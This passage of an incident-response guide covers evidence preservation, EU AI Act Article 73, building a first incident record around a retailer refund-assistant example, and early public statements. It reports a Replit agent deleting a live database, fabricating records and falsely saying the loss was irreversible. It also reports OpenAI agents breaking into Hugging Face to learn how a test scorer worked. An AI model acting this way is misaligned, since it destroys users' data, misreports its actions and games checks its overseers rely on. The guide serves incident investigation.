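The model's product name isn't enough to identify the version that was running, because a supplier may release a new version under the same name. AI Investigations warns that suppliers update models silently and that within weeks nobody may be able to tell which version was running. Similarly, if a colleague corrects the returns policy and keeps its file name, a log that recorded only the name will point to the corrected text instead of the original.

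Investigators also need to be able to link the records from each session. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends giving each session a number that appears in every log. Without that number, an investigator would have to match passages, tool calls and replies by their times, and at 200 refund requests an hour, some matches would be wrong.

### Why running the prompt again is no substitute

Typing a customer's request into the assistant again is an unreliable way to check a complaint. If the assistant wrongly refuses one in twenty valid requests, it would usually accept the repeated request, and a company that relied on this check would doubt 19 out of 20 customers who had complained honestly.

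Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee that the same prompt will produce the same output. It removes the deliberate randomness, but suppliers process requests in batches, and tiny rounding differences between batches can still lead the model to choose a different word.

The model may not get the same input either. Besides the customer's words, the input includes the retrieved passages, the earlier conversation, any stored memory and perhaps the date. A kettle that was 12 days old on Tuesday is 14 days old on Thursday, and somebody may have corrected the index in between.

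Replaying a saved setup is useful for estimating how often it fails, but it can't show what the assistant told a particular customer during the incident. This is why the Coalition for Secure AI calls it essential to preserve the model's raw output.

Privacy settings may leave no raw output to preserve. Microsoft observes that AI systems often keep few logs, delete them soon and strip out identities, which leaves investigators less evidence of what a user saw or what data the model accessed. It recommends settling the conflict between privacy and investigation before an incident.

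For prompts that are too sensitive to store in full, the Isle of Man centre suggests storing either the text with personal details removed or only a hash (a short code calculated from the text) with the time, user and model. Removing personal details would work much better in the kettle case, because an investigator needs the purchase date, the decision and the policy quoted, but not the customer's name. A hash would be nearly useless there, because nobody can turn it back into the conversation. It can only confirm that a text somebody already has matches the original exactly.

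Once an incident begins, the retailer can suspend automatic deletion for refund conversations from the days in question. Keeping every conversation indefinitely would be harder to justify to customers or a privacy regulator.

### Showing that nobody has changed the copies

Months later, a customer's lawyer may ask how the retailer knows that its copy of the log is genuine. Staff can use a hash to check this. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a file of any size into a code of 64 characters, and changing one comma produces a completely different code. If staff calculate the code when they copy the log and get the same one then, nobody has changed the copy in between.

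A hash can't show that the log was accurate when staff copied it. A hash kept in the same folder as the log also proves little, because anyone who can edit the log can calculate a new hash and replace the old one. The retailer could email the hashes to an outside lawyer the same day.

Access control restricts the copies to the few people who need to read them. Nobody needs to edit or delete them, and some storage systems can block all changes to a file for a set period. Investigators then work on a second copy. Restricting access also protects customers, because the evidence may contain their addresses and complaints.

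A chain of custody is a written record of everyone who has held a piece of evidence and what they did with it. The Coalition for Secure AI tells responders to maintain one but doesn't explain how. For the refund log, the first entry might read: "10:31, Ana Lind exported all refund conversations since Monday 00:00 from the chat log, saved them to the evidence folder and recorded the hash." Anyone who later moves or copies the file adds a line. A missing line doesn't prove tampering, but the other side in a dispute could use it to suggest tampering.

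### A model's explanation of its own behaviour

Staff can also ask the assistant why it refused the refund. It will probably give a clear and confident answer, which may be wrong.

Replit, a software company, offers an AI agent that writes and runs programs. In July 2025 the agent deleted a customer's live database. It had also fabricated records. According to AI Investigations, the agent claimed after the deletion that it had "panicked" and that nobody could reverse the deletion. In fact, the deletion was reversible. A user who believed the data was lost might have given up on it, or damaged a good backup while trying to rebuild the database by hand.

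A model produces an explanation as it produces any other text, by continuing from its context. It can't reliably look back at the calculations behind an earlier answer. People use the word "panicked" to explain rash acts, and its appearance in the agent's reply reveals very little about why the agent deleted the database. In a new conversation, the model has even less to go on because it doesn't have the text of the failure. The wording of the question also matters, since asking "Why did you apply the 10-day limit?" encourages the model to explain a 10-day limit even if it never received one.

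AI Investigations advises responders not to question an agent at first, and to treat everything it writes as evidence to be checked. Questions in the original session would add text to the evidence. Once staff have saved the session, they can question a copy and use the answers as leads. If an assistant mentions an old policy, staff can check the record of retrieved documents to see whether it received one. If an agent claims that data is permanently lost, an engineer should check the backups.

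Notes that a model wrote before it acted are usually better evidence than an explanation it gives afterwards, because no investigator's question could have influenced them. The notes can still leave out what caused the decision.

### Whether Article 73(6) forbids any change

Some guides tell companies to change nothing after an incident, citing the European Union's AI Act. AI Investigations warns against patches, updates and configuration clean-up because Article 73 prohibits changes that affect a later evaluation of the causes. A compliance guide from Standard Intelligence calls the prohibition "absolute" and says it applies before any repair. If they were right, a company might hesitate to roll back a dangerous system.

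The European Union's *Article 73* is worded more narrowly. Paragraph 6 applies to the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as a tool for assessing job applicants, after a serious incident, such as a death. The provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not carry out "any investigation which involves altering the AI system concerned" in a way that may affect a later evaluation of the causes.

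The restriction applies to investigations that alter the system, such as retraining a model to test a theory about the failure. Switching off a use case to protect people is containment, so the restriction doesn't cover it. Even for an investigation, the provider only has to inform the authorities, and the paragraph doesn't require it to wait for permission. An absolute ban on changes would also contradict the duty to take corrective action, which usually means changing something.

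The guides' wider reading has some official support. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts any change that could harm the assessment as an alteration that requires notice. Its examples include updating software or changing the configuration of a component directly involved, overwriting data, disabling monitoring and modifying logs. On this reading, a provider might have to notify the authorities before a rollback, or even before changing some switches. The draft requires only notice and does not forbid the change itself. It is also unfinished, with gaps where examples should be.

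*EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), a summary by the law firm Freshfields, describes the Commission's examples as changes that could make later analysis unreliable. Before each change, engineers can therefore ask whether an outsider with the saved copies could still work out what happened. A rollback passes this test if it leaves the version it replaces, along with that version's settings and logs, intact, but wiping the logs fails.

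It is less clear when the restriction begins. Paragraph 6 describes what a provider must do "following the reporting" of an incident, but containment usually comes before any report. A provider that altered the system to investigate on the first day and reported on the fourteenth could argue that it had followed the paragraph's wording, but it would have defeated the purpose. The safer course is to stop the harm at once, save the system's earlier state, and notify the authorities before making any change beyond containment. That notice can be short, because the article allows an incomplete first report.

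These rules probably don't cover the kettle refusals, because deciding kettle refunds is not one of the Act's high-risk uses. A company that rents a model for hiring decisions should be more careful. This reference would usually call that company a deployer, but the Act's definition of a provider includes anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under their own name. The provider's duties can also pass to a deployer that can't reach the provider, and the draft guidance counts getting no answer within 24 hours as being unable to reach them.

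The restriction may not bind anyone in practice yet. Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, and the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, did not change the article. But the Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules will apply from December 2027 for uses such as hiring and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus also allows the AI Office, the EU body that supervises some large providers, to order a company it supervises to retain data and documents. Purging conversation histories could breach such an order, even if the company did it to contain an incident.

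## The first record: times, use case and affected people

The saved copies will let an investigator reconstruct the failure later, but on the first day responders need a one-page record that anyone joining them can read in two minutes. *Enterprise AI Governance Best Practices*, a handbook from the International Foundation for Information Technology (IF4IT), recommends 26 fields for an incident record, including root cause, closure decision and lessons learned, which nobody can fill in on the first day. The first page needs the times, the use case, the affected people and a list of what is still unknown.

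A variation on the kettle case shows what each field is for. On Tuesday 1 December 2026 in Dublin, where winter time matches Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the lead orders refunds switched off at 10:18, and the dashboard soon shows "off". But the servers read that setting only when they restart, so the assistant keeps deciding refunds. At 13:32 a support worker notices a new refusal. An engineer then blocks refund requests at the gateway, and the assistant makes its last refund decision at 13:40.

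### The times

| Time | What to enter | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Fault began | The earliest moment at which the system gave wrong results | How many people the fault reached |
| First signal | The first sign that staff could have noticed, even if nobody did | How long detection took |
| Awareness | The first report to staff, and the moment they confirmed it | Legal deadlines |
| Decision | When the lead chose what to stop, and what the lead knew then | Whether the choice was reasonable |
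| Pause ordered | When the lead gave the order, and to whom | How long the order took to carry out |
| Last bad output | The last wrong result that left the system | How many people the fault reached |
| Each message sent | The time, channel, exact words and approver | Whether the company had grounds for what it said |

Staff should write every time in UTC, because the provider's log, the chat log and an engineer's screenshots may all use different time zones.

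Each time also needs a source and a level of confidence. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) proposes a report template in which the reporter marks each date as known, estimated or unknown. The EU's voluntary code of practice for providers of general-purpose models accepts best approximations when dates are unclear, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. An estimate is more useful with a limit, such as "09:00, and no later than 09:04".

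Official forms don't record times precisely enough for the first hours. The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), a draft form, has separate fields for the dates of the incident, the date it was detected and the date the company became aware that it had to report it. Only the detection field includes a time of day. On that form, the retailer's incident would begin and end on 1 December, with no record of the failed pause.

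The failed pause greatly changes the count of affected people. The retailer gets 300 refund requests an hour. If staff took 10:18 as the end of the incident, they would count 78 minutes of requests, or 390 people. The right figure is 1,400, because another 1,010 people asked for a refund after the company thought it had stopped the assistant. Even a working switch takes a few minutes to stop the assistant, and queued work can make the delay longer.

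Nobody knows which wrong refusal was the last until someone has checked every decision, so the safe entry is the assistant's last refund decision of any kind.

"End date" is a poor name for this field. Sidhu and colleagues point out that it could mean the day somebody fixed the system, the day the harm stopped or the day the company put the harm right. Their template uses the date of the return to normal functioning. For the retailer, that could be weeks away, long after the last wrong refusal. A customer still waiting for money on Friday would probably choose a different date.

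The record of messages matters for a similar reason. At 11:30 the retailer posted on its help page that staff now decided all refund requests. Everyone at the company believed this, but it was false. If the record includes the exact words of the message and the source of the belief, which was the dashboard, staff can correct the message quickly and later show that it was an honest mistake.

### Why the start time moves backwards

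The start time first entered in a record is usually the time of the first complaint, which is nearly always later than the actual start. Suppose the assistant wrongly refuses 21 customers an hour and one in twenty complains that morning. That makes about one complaint an hour, so the first arrives on average 57 minutes after the fault began, even if those customers write at once.

Staff then search the log backwards from 09:40 and find a wrong refusal at 09:04. They move the recorded start back each time they find an earlier case, and forward only if an early case turns out to be a correct refusal. To know when to stop searching, they need evidence that the system was working before a certain time. Suppose they check 60 random decisions made between 08:00 and 09:00 and find no errors. A fault with a 7% error rate would produce 60 clean results only about 1% of the time ($0.93^{60} \approx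 0.013$), so it had probably not started yet, though a fault with a lower error rate could have.

A fault can also begin long before it causes harm. In July 2017 Facebook introduced a video upload function that, combined with other features, could give one user full access to another's profile. Attackers exploited the flaw about 14 months later, from 14 to 28 September 2018, according to Ireland's privacy regulator, the Data Protection Commission (2024). If an old returns policy had been in the retailer's index since spring but first reached a customer on Tuesday, the record should give both dates.

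Some incidents have no clear start or end. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is still unclear when the harmful parts of the algorithm came into use. The end is also unclear, because some children went into foster care as a result of the accusations.

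### The use case

This part of the record covers what the system was supposed to do and for whom, which version was in use, and what a person checked before the result took effect. For the retailer, it could read: "The system decides refund requests from online customers under the 30-day policy, using version 14 of the refund instructions. No person checks a refusal before the customer sees it." From the last sentence, a newcomer can tell that every wrong refusal in the log has already reached a customer.

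Sidhu and colleagues' template separates intended use from actual use, a distinction worth copying. The retailer built the assistant for online customers, but staff in its shops may have started typing in refund questions from people at the counter. Any count based on online accounts would miss those people.

For an agent, the use case also includes everything it had permission to access. AI Investigations recommends listing every account, tool and permission the agent held, and checking the list against the services themselves, because operators routinely underestimate how much access they granted.

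The record should also list the other uses that share a component with the failing one, and the state of each. If nobody has checked repairs, the entry should be "Repairs: not checked". That is less comfortable to write than "no known problem" but much more useful to the lead, because "no known problem" could mean either that somebody has tested that use or that nobody has looked at it.

If the same symptom returns, staff have to decide whether to add it to the existing record. Paeth and colleagues group cases as variants of one incident if they share causes and systems and lead to similar harms. In the first hours nobody knows the cause, so it is simpler to open a new record and link it to the first.

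### The affected people

The record already needs separate counts of people exposed, people wrongly treated and people harmed. The retailer should add a fourth count, of affected people for whom it has a working address or phone number. This count determines whether the company can put things right by contacting people directly or also needs a public notice.

The number of people whose data was exposed can be much higher than the number whose data reached someone else. In the 2023 ChatGPT leak, OpenAI believed that few of the exposed payment details reached anyone.

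A count of users can miss nearly everyone affected. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects applicants, the user is the recruiter, and one recruiter may have used it to judge 400 people. None of those applicants used the system, and some may not know it exists. The Commission's draft form has a field for the estimated number of users affected but none for other people. Sidhu and colleagues ask for separate counts of users and non-users. In the Dutch case, the children in foster care would appear only in the count of non-users.

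The record should also note groups for whom the same error does more damage, such as children, patients and people with little money. A late refund is a nuisance to most customers, but someone who returned a wheelchair may need the money to buy a replacement. The retailer can find such orders by checking what people bought. It shouldn't guess which customers are disabled or poor, or start collecting health data to fill in the field.

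### Counting the wrongly treated

The fault lasted four hours and 40 minutes, from 09:00 to 13:40. At 300 requests an hour, that makes 1,400 requests, or 1,400 people exposed if each person asked once. Some probably asked again after a refusal, so staff should count customer accounts as well as requests.

To estimate how many people the assistant treated wrongly, staff list all 1,400 decisions, pick 100 at random by computer, and check each against the written policy and the purchase date. At three minutes a case, five people can check all 100 in an hour. Staff can't base the estimate on complaints, because people who were wrongly refused are far more likely to complain.

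They find seven wrong decisions. Seven per cent of 1,400 is 98, but another random 100 might have contained four or eleven. The Wilson interval is a standard way to put a range on a proportion from a sample:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the share of wrong decisions in the sample (0.07), $n$ is the sample size (100), and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% range. The result is

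$$\frac{0.0892 \pm 0.0536}{1.0384}, \quad \text{or } 3.4\% \text{ to } 13.7\%.$$

Multiplying this range by 1,400 gives roughly 50 to 190 people. If staff repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true number. The textbook alternative, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, does badly when errors are rare. If the sample contained no errors, it would give a range from zero to zero, whereas the Wilson interval would run from zero to 52 wrong decisions.

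The lead had been planning on a guess of ten wrong refusals an hour, but the sample gives 98 for this period, or 21 an hour.

If engineers establish that the fault began at 09:30 instead of 09:00, the number exposed falls by 150, to 1,250, but the estimated number of wrong decisions stays at 98. All seven errors in the sample must then have come from the period after 09:30, which includes only about 89 of the sampled cases, so the error rate is about 7.8%. Applying the earlier 7% rate to the 1,250 would incorrectly give 88 wrong decisions.

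If the fault instead began at 08:00, the number of people exposed rises to 1,700. Applying 7% to all of them gives 119 wrong decisions, but this is only a guess because the sample contained nothing from the extra hour. Staff need a second sample from 08:00 to 09:00.

An estimate is good enough for the afternoon's decisions and the next public update, but the retailer can't use it to decide whom to pay. Checking 400 cases instead of 100 would take 20 hours of work and roughly halve the range, to between about 70 and 140 if the error rate stayed the same. With a little more work, staff can check every refusal and replace the estimate with a list of names. If a third of requests are invalid, there are about 565 refusals, which ten people can read in just under three hours.

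### A filled-in record

This is the retailer's record as it stands at 15:10 on Tuesday. All times are UTC.

| Field | Entry | Source and confidence |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | The assistant refused refunds that the 30-day policy allows | Four complaints and seven sampled cases; known |
| Fault began | 09:00 | Earliest wrong refusal found is 09:04, and 60 decisions from the hour before 09:00 were correct; estimated |
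| First signal | 09:31, a customer objected in the chat | Chat log, which nobody read until 14:20; known |
| Awareness | 09:40, first complaint to staff; 10:15, staff confirmed a pattern | Support tickets; known |
| Decision | 10:17, stop refunds only; nobody had checked the other jobs | Lead's note; known |
| Pause ordered | 10:18, by phone to the engineer on call; setting changed 10:21 | Phone record and settings history; known |
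| Last bad output | 13:40, the assistant's last refund decision | Decision log and refund accounts; known, next check 09:00 Wednesday |
| Messages | 11:30, help page; 13:55, correction on the same page; next due 16:00 | Saved copies with the approver's name; known |
| Use case | Decides online refunds; instructions version 14; no human check before a refusal | Settings export; known |
| Model version | Asked the provider at 10:40, no answer yet | Unknown |
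| Uses with shared parts | Product questions and repairs: 75 conversations checked, no errors found. Order tracking: not checked | Reviewers' notes; known |
| Exposed | 1,400 | Decision log, before removing repeat requests; estimated |
| Wrongly treated | About 98, range 50 to 190 | Seven of 100 random decisions; estimated |
| Harmed | One confirmed, a customer who threw a kettle away; total unknown | Phone call at 14:05 |
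| Reachable | 1,340 have an email address | Customer database, addresses not tested; estimated |
| Higher-risk groups | 22 requests about mobility aids or baby equipment | Order database; known |
| Cause | Not established | See open questions |

**Open questions**

- Did the assistant receive an old policy with a 10-day limit? The log of retrieved documents should settle this. Ana Lind, by 16:30.
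- Do the wrong refusals begin with the first use of Monday's edited instructions? The version number on each decision should settle this. Engineer on call, by 17:00.
- Do the servers ignore other switches too? The engineer will test each one on a spare server on Wednesday.

**Corrections**

- 11:20. "Fault began" changed from 09:40 to 09:00. The first entry used the time of the first complaint.
- 13:45. "Refunds paused since 10:21" was wrong. The assistant continued to decide refunds until 13:40.

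### Keeping observation apart from interpretation

An observation is something a person saw or a log contains. An interpretation adds a reason, and people often include one in a sentence without noticing.

| Interpretation | Observation |
|---|---|
| The assistant applied the old policy | The reply to the kettle customer gave a limit of 10 days |
| The assistant hallucinated a rule | The 10-day limit does not appear in the current policy, version 8 |
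| The pause worked | The dashboard showed "off" at 10:21 |
| Monday's edit broke refunds | A colleague edited the refund instructions at 16:50 on Monday; the earliest wrong refusal found so far is 09:04 on Tuesday |

"The pause worked" was the expensive one on this Tuesday, because nobody checks a fact that is already in the record.

Even recording a "wrong refusal" involves judgement, because someone had to compare the decision with a policy. The record should therefore state which version of the policy reviewers used, and a second person should look at doubtful cases.

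The template by Sidhu and colleagues separates description from explanation well. Its description field is for what the system did or failed to do, with an instruction to avoid causal explanations, and suspected factors go in a separate field. The Commission's draft form is weaker because its main description box combines what went wrong, the effects and the likely cause, though it has separate sections for preliminary findings and the final conclusion.

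Engineers can't investigate without guesses, but these belong in the list of open questions, written so that evidence can settle them. AI Investigations suggests holding several explanations at once and noting what evidence would distinguish them. It lists five: a malfunction, misuse or outside manipulation, an agent pursuing a goal nobody gave it, an operator error, and an incident that did not happen as described. The last is easy to forget, but the kettle customer, for example, may have misread the receipt and bought the kettle 42 days ago.

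Each question needs an owner and a time, or it will sit there until someone guesses the answer.

When an entry turns out to be wrong, staff should leave it and add a dated correction. Somebody may have acted on the old entry, and a reviewer needs to see what the lead believed at the time. A lead who thought the fault began at 09:40 and the pause took effect at 10:21 would expect about 200 exposed customers, and could reasonably call in fewer people than a longer fault would need. If staff overwrite the times, that decision will look careless. An unexplained change to a start time can also look like an attempt to hide something. In a shared document, people should add lines instead of editing cells, even if the software keeps old versions.

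### What research on incident records finds missing

Most research on AI incident records examines public databases rather than companies' own logs. *Why We Need to Know More* (Turri and Dzombak, 2022) compared the fields of three such databases. Two dated incidents only by year. The databases tended to cover the sector and location but lacked critical information about the causes of harm, its impact and the response to it.

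Turri and Dzombak use terms from biology to distinguish what an observer can see, such as inputs and outputs (phenotypical information), from the underlying factors (genotypical information). They think a database has to hold much more phenotypical information before anyone can work out the underlying factors. They also want longer timelines than aviation or cybersecurity databases hold, because a change to the data or a retraining months earlier may explain an AI failure.

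Little seems to have changed by 2026. In a talk at the May workshop on AI incidents, Turri, of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, again identified a lack of observable detail about the systems and a reliance on second-hand accounts, according to the abstract NIST published. The slides, *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026), add that causes are hard to infer from what an observer can see, and that things can go wrong at many points, including during the response to an earlier incident. The slides contain no new measurements, so the detailed evidence is still the comparison from 2022.

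Turri proposes a mandatory federal database of first-hand reports, a channel for anonymous reports, and a register of AI systems that exists before anything fails. Aviation's confidential reporting system, which has collected more than a million reports from pilots, mechanics and others, offers some support for the anonymous channel.

None of this would help the retailer on Tuesday, but only its own staff can fill the gaps. A journalist can write in January that a shop's chatbot refused refunds, but only staff who were there can record that no person checked the refusals, or that the switch failed for over three hours.

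### Lawyers' concerns about the record

The same details could help a customer who sues. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. A judge could therefore read a careless line in a log, such as "we knew the index was a mess". Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communication with a lawyer for legal advice, and the work-product doctrine protects material that a party prepared because it expected a lawsuit.

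Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, interviewed 69 lawyers, investigators, insurers and others about the response to cyberattacks. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged a final written report, and about half normally told investigators not to write one. Those who allowed a report wanted only facts, and one gave investigators the rule "no adjectives, no adverbs". Some lawyers accepted a bare timeline of events when they would have refused a full report. Interviews can't show how common these practices are, and the study is about final reports on attacks, not the first log of a malfunction.

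Relying on privilege for the incident record would be unwise. Debevoise's *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026), a law firm's review of US rulings, explains that courts look at what work an outside investigator did. In a 2017 case about the insurer Premera, the investigators kept doing the same work after lawyers took over, with only a new reporting line and a "privileged" label, and the court counted this against protection. The retailer has an even weaker claim, because it needs its log to run the response and would keep one even if nobody sued. Courts outside the United States follow other rules.

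Running two separate investigations can work. After a data breach, the American retailer Target ran one in the ordinary course of business and another, with a different team, to inform its lawyers. A court viewed this favourably in 2015. In a later case, the second investigation seemed to exist only on paper, and the company had to hand over the report. For the refund failure, times, counts and actions would go in the ordinary record, while lawyers would direct any analysis of who is liable. Debevoise also advises against circulating the lawyers' report widely or including repair recommendations in it.

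The first record should contain only facts, but a company can misuse that rule to avoid embarrassing ones. One investigator told Schwarcz and colleagues about spending two or three days on wording because the lawyers did not want a report to describe a server as vulnerable. The refund switch's failure for more than three hours is embarrassing, but it belongs in the record because the count of affected customers is wrong without it. If the log already contains a rash guess, staff should add a dated correction rather than delete the guess.

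Missing documents make an incident harder to reconstruct later, including for a regulator, as nearly everyone Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed accepted. They can also lead to fines. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Inquiries into Meta Platforms Ireland Limited (Token Breach)* sets out fines of €251 million after the Facebook breach. Most of this was for the design of the system, but €8 million was for leaving out information that Meta could and should have included in its notification, and €3 million, about 1% of the total, was for having no contemporaneous record of the facts. The Commission's *Inquiry into Meta Platforms Ireland Limited*, a separate case about passwords that Meta had stored in readable form, found two more failures to document a breach.

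The European duty behind these cases covers breaches of personal data, such as the assistant showing one customer another's address, but not a wrongly refused refund. At 10:15, nobody at the retailer can be sure that no such breach has happened.

If staff draft the record with a public chatbot, the other side in a legal case may be able to read those exchanges. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff ruled in February 2026 that neither privilege nor the work-product doctrine protected a defendant's exchanges with an AI platform. But a Michigan court that month protected a party's AI-assisted drafting as work product, according to K&L Gates' *Generative AI Data Attorney Client Privilege and the Work Product Doctrine* (2026). Because the law is unsettled, staff should avoid discussing possible causes or blame with an outside chatbot, and should enter the times themselves.

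## Why an early explanation is risky, and what to say instead

By 11:30 on the day of the refund failure, customers are asking the retailer what is going on. The retailer could tell them that its assistant has wrongly refused some refunds, what to do if it refused theirs, and why it happened. Companies often combine these in one paragraph, but each needs different evidence. Four confirmed complaints are enough evidence to tell people about the failure. Advice to keep the item and the receipt does no harm even if it proves unnecessary. The explanation depends on an investigation that has barely started, so it should usually wait.

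Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) is a fairly good example to follow. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, published the notice on 16 July, a few days after AI agents broke into its servers. It told users that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials. It advised them to replace their access tokens and check recent activity on their accounts, although it was still working out whether the break-in had affected any customer data. It also said it did not know which AI model had powered the agents.

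### First accounts of the Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face's one guess was that the agents ran on either a commercial model that somebody had tricked into ignoring its restrictions or a freely downloadable model that had none. Both possibilities were wrong. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own and had been running on its GPT-5.6 Sol model and an unreleased research model during an internal test of hacking ability, with some safeguards deliberately turned off. By then Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The wrong guess did little harm, because Hugging Face had admitted that it didn't know and its advice to users didn't depend on the guess.

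OpenAI named its models only a day after it first suspected them, but it had good evidence. According to its August technical report, on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. The same server name and outside account also appeared in both companies' investigations. When two organisations' separate records match in this way, a company can reasonably say who or what was responsible without waiting weeks.

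OpenAI had less support for its explanation of why the agents had done it. It called its July findings preliminary, but also wrote "All evidence suggests" that the models were intent on solving the test, and described them as taking test solutions from Hugging Face's database. Three researchers then spent six days at OpenAI for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the automatic scorer worked, rather than at stealing answers. OpenAI's technical report, published the same day in August, still describes the agents as looking for solutions.

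In both accounts, the agents were trying to cheat on a test, but the difference between the accounts affects the repair. METR found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually been given tasks that were accidentally impossible. A developer who thought only about stolen answers might secure the answers and leave the impossible tasks in. METR's account may also need revising, since the researchers had to rely on often unreliable AI agents to read most of the material. But if two groups with access to much of the same data still disagreed after five weeks, "All evidence suggests" was too strong for the first public statement.

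The scale of the attack was also unclear at first. In late July, the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* referred to two agents, but METR later counted about 700 that took part. OpenAI had named two models, which the article may have confused with two agents.

Even a correct early explanation can end an investigation too soon. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring alert on 27 June led responders to unusual activity by agents in a test, but on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. Engineers took the service offline, closed the weakness and resumed testing on 7 July. The activity that led to the Hugging Face breach began the next day. The engineers were right about the weakness, but the incident response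 leaders had not realized that the agents were also communicating with each other. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as missed warning signs. The retailer could make a similar mistake if it found an old returns policy in its index, deleted it and stopped investigating.

A company that waits for a full explanation can face pressure to say more sooner. Within three days of OpenAI's disclosure, executives at other AI companies were demanding more detail, and OpenAI promised a report without giving a date (Fortune (2026)). METR accepts that a full investigation of an agent's misbehaviour can take weeks or months, but suggests that narrower investigations could establish basic facts sooner, as The Decoder reports. A company can therefore promise a date for the basic facts without promising to identify the cause.

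### Suspicion without evidence in November 2026

If a company says nothing about the cause of an incident, other people will suggest one. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, separate failures disrupted Microsoft's email and office tools, payments at JPMorgan Chase, several Apple services and a classified network at the NSA. Another failure grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours. By 18 November, many people suspected AI, and Mathis (2026) had put that suspicion in a headline, *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*

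*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the government and the companies saw no sign that the outages were linked or that an attacker had caused them. Microsoft ruled out AI and agents as causes. It blamed its outage partly on a recent server upgrade, and later traced the problem to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer. The upgrade played a part, but anyone who accepted it as the full explanation would have missed the defect.

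The NSA's outage is harder to summarise. The agency said its network went down during routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems had failed to restart after staff installed urgent security patches. AI had helped find the flaws those patches repaired. Both statements can be true, since installing patches is maintenance, but they leave very different impressions. AI did not cause the outage in the way the headline suggested, but it would also be misleading to say that AI had nothing to do with it.

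Microsoft's denial shows that a company can sometimes rule out one cause before it knows the real one. This is worth doing when many people believe the wrong story, provided someone has checked. At 11:30 the retailer can't yet rule out a fault in the model, because the provider hasn't answered its question about the version.

### What a correction leaves behind

Some readers will go on using a wrong explanation even after the company corrects it. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. In the best-known experiment, by Johnson and Seifert (1994), people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. They first read that there were oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and later that the closet had been empty. Many remembered the correction but still relied on the paint and gas when they answered questions about the fire, such as why there was so much smoke. The correction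 worked better when it came with another cause for the fire, such as arson.

The usual explanation is that people build a story in which each event has a cause, and if a cause is withdrawn without a replacement, they go back to the one they read first. In experiments of this kind, a plain retraction typically only halves the number of references to the false detail. If the retailer blames an old document at 11:30 and withdraws the claim at 16:00 without offering another explanation, many customers will probably still think an old document was responsible, and so will some of the engineers who are supposed to be looking for other causes.

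The average effect is small, however. *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants. The effect that remained after a correction was a correlation of −0.05 (the minus sign shows only the direction). Suppose two groups are the same size, and one person is picked at random from those who read the false claim and its correction, and another from those who never saw the claim. The first person would rely on the claim more than the second about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the correction had worked completely. The result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045).

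Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked less well when the false claim came from a credible source, when people had heard it several times, and when the correction came late. All three conditions are likely when a company explains its own failure, newspapers repeat the explanation, and engineers disprove it a week later. In the company's favour, corrections worked better when they came from the source of the false claim and when they gave a coherent account.

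Researchers still disagree about how well corrections work in general. Chan and Albarracin's meta-analysis on science misinformation found that attempts to debunk false claims were unsuccessful on average. Their *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025) defends that result against critics. None of this research tested a retailer's help page. The continued influence effect is therefore only a modest reason to hold back an explanation. The better reason is that many first explanations turn out to be wrong or incomplete.

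### Cruise in October 2023

Cruise gave a broadly correct cause for a crash but left out the most important fact. The company, which was mostly owned by General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman on a crossing and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

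Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what Cruise had told officials. The firm collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people, and Cruise filed the firm's report with California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024). The table is based on that report, and all times are Pacific.

| Time | What staff at Cruise knew | What Cruise told others |
|---|---|---|
| 9:29 p.m. | The crash happens. Within minutes Cruise has a 14-second video that ends before the dragging. A contractor at the scene later sees blood two to three car lengths from where the car stopped | |
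| 12:16 a.m. | Managers have seen only the short video | Staff draft a line for reporters saying that the car came to a complete stop immediately after the impact |
| 12:53 a.m. | No change | Cruise posts a statement that does not mention the dragging |
| 2:14 a.m. | A full 45-second video is ready, but nobody gets an alert until 6:28 | |
| 3:45 a.m. | A director posts in a chat channel with 77 members that the car moved after the collision, and confirms that the woman was probably underneath | |
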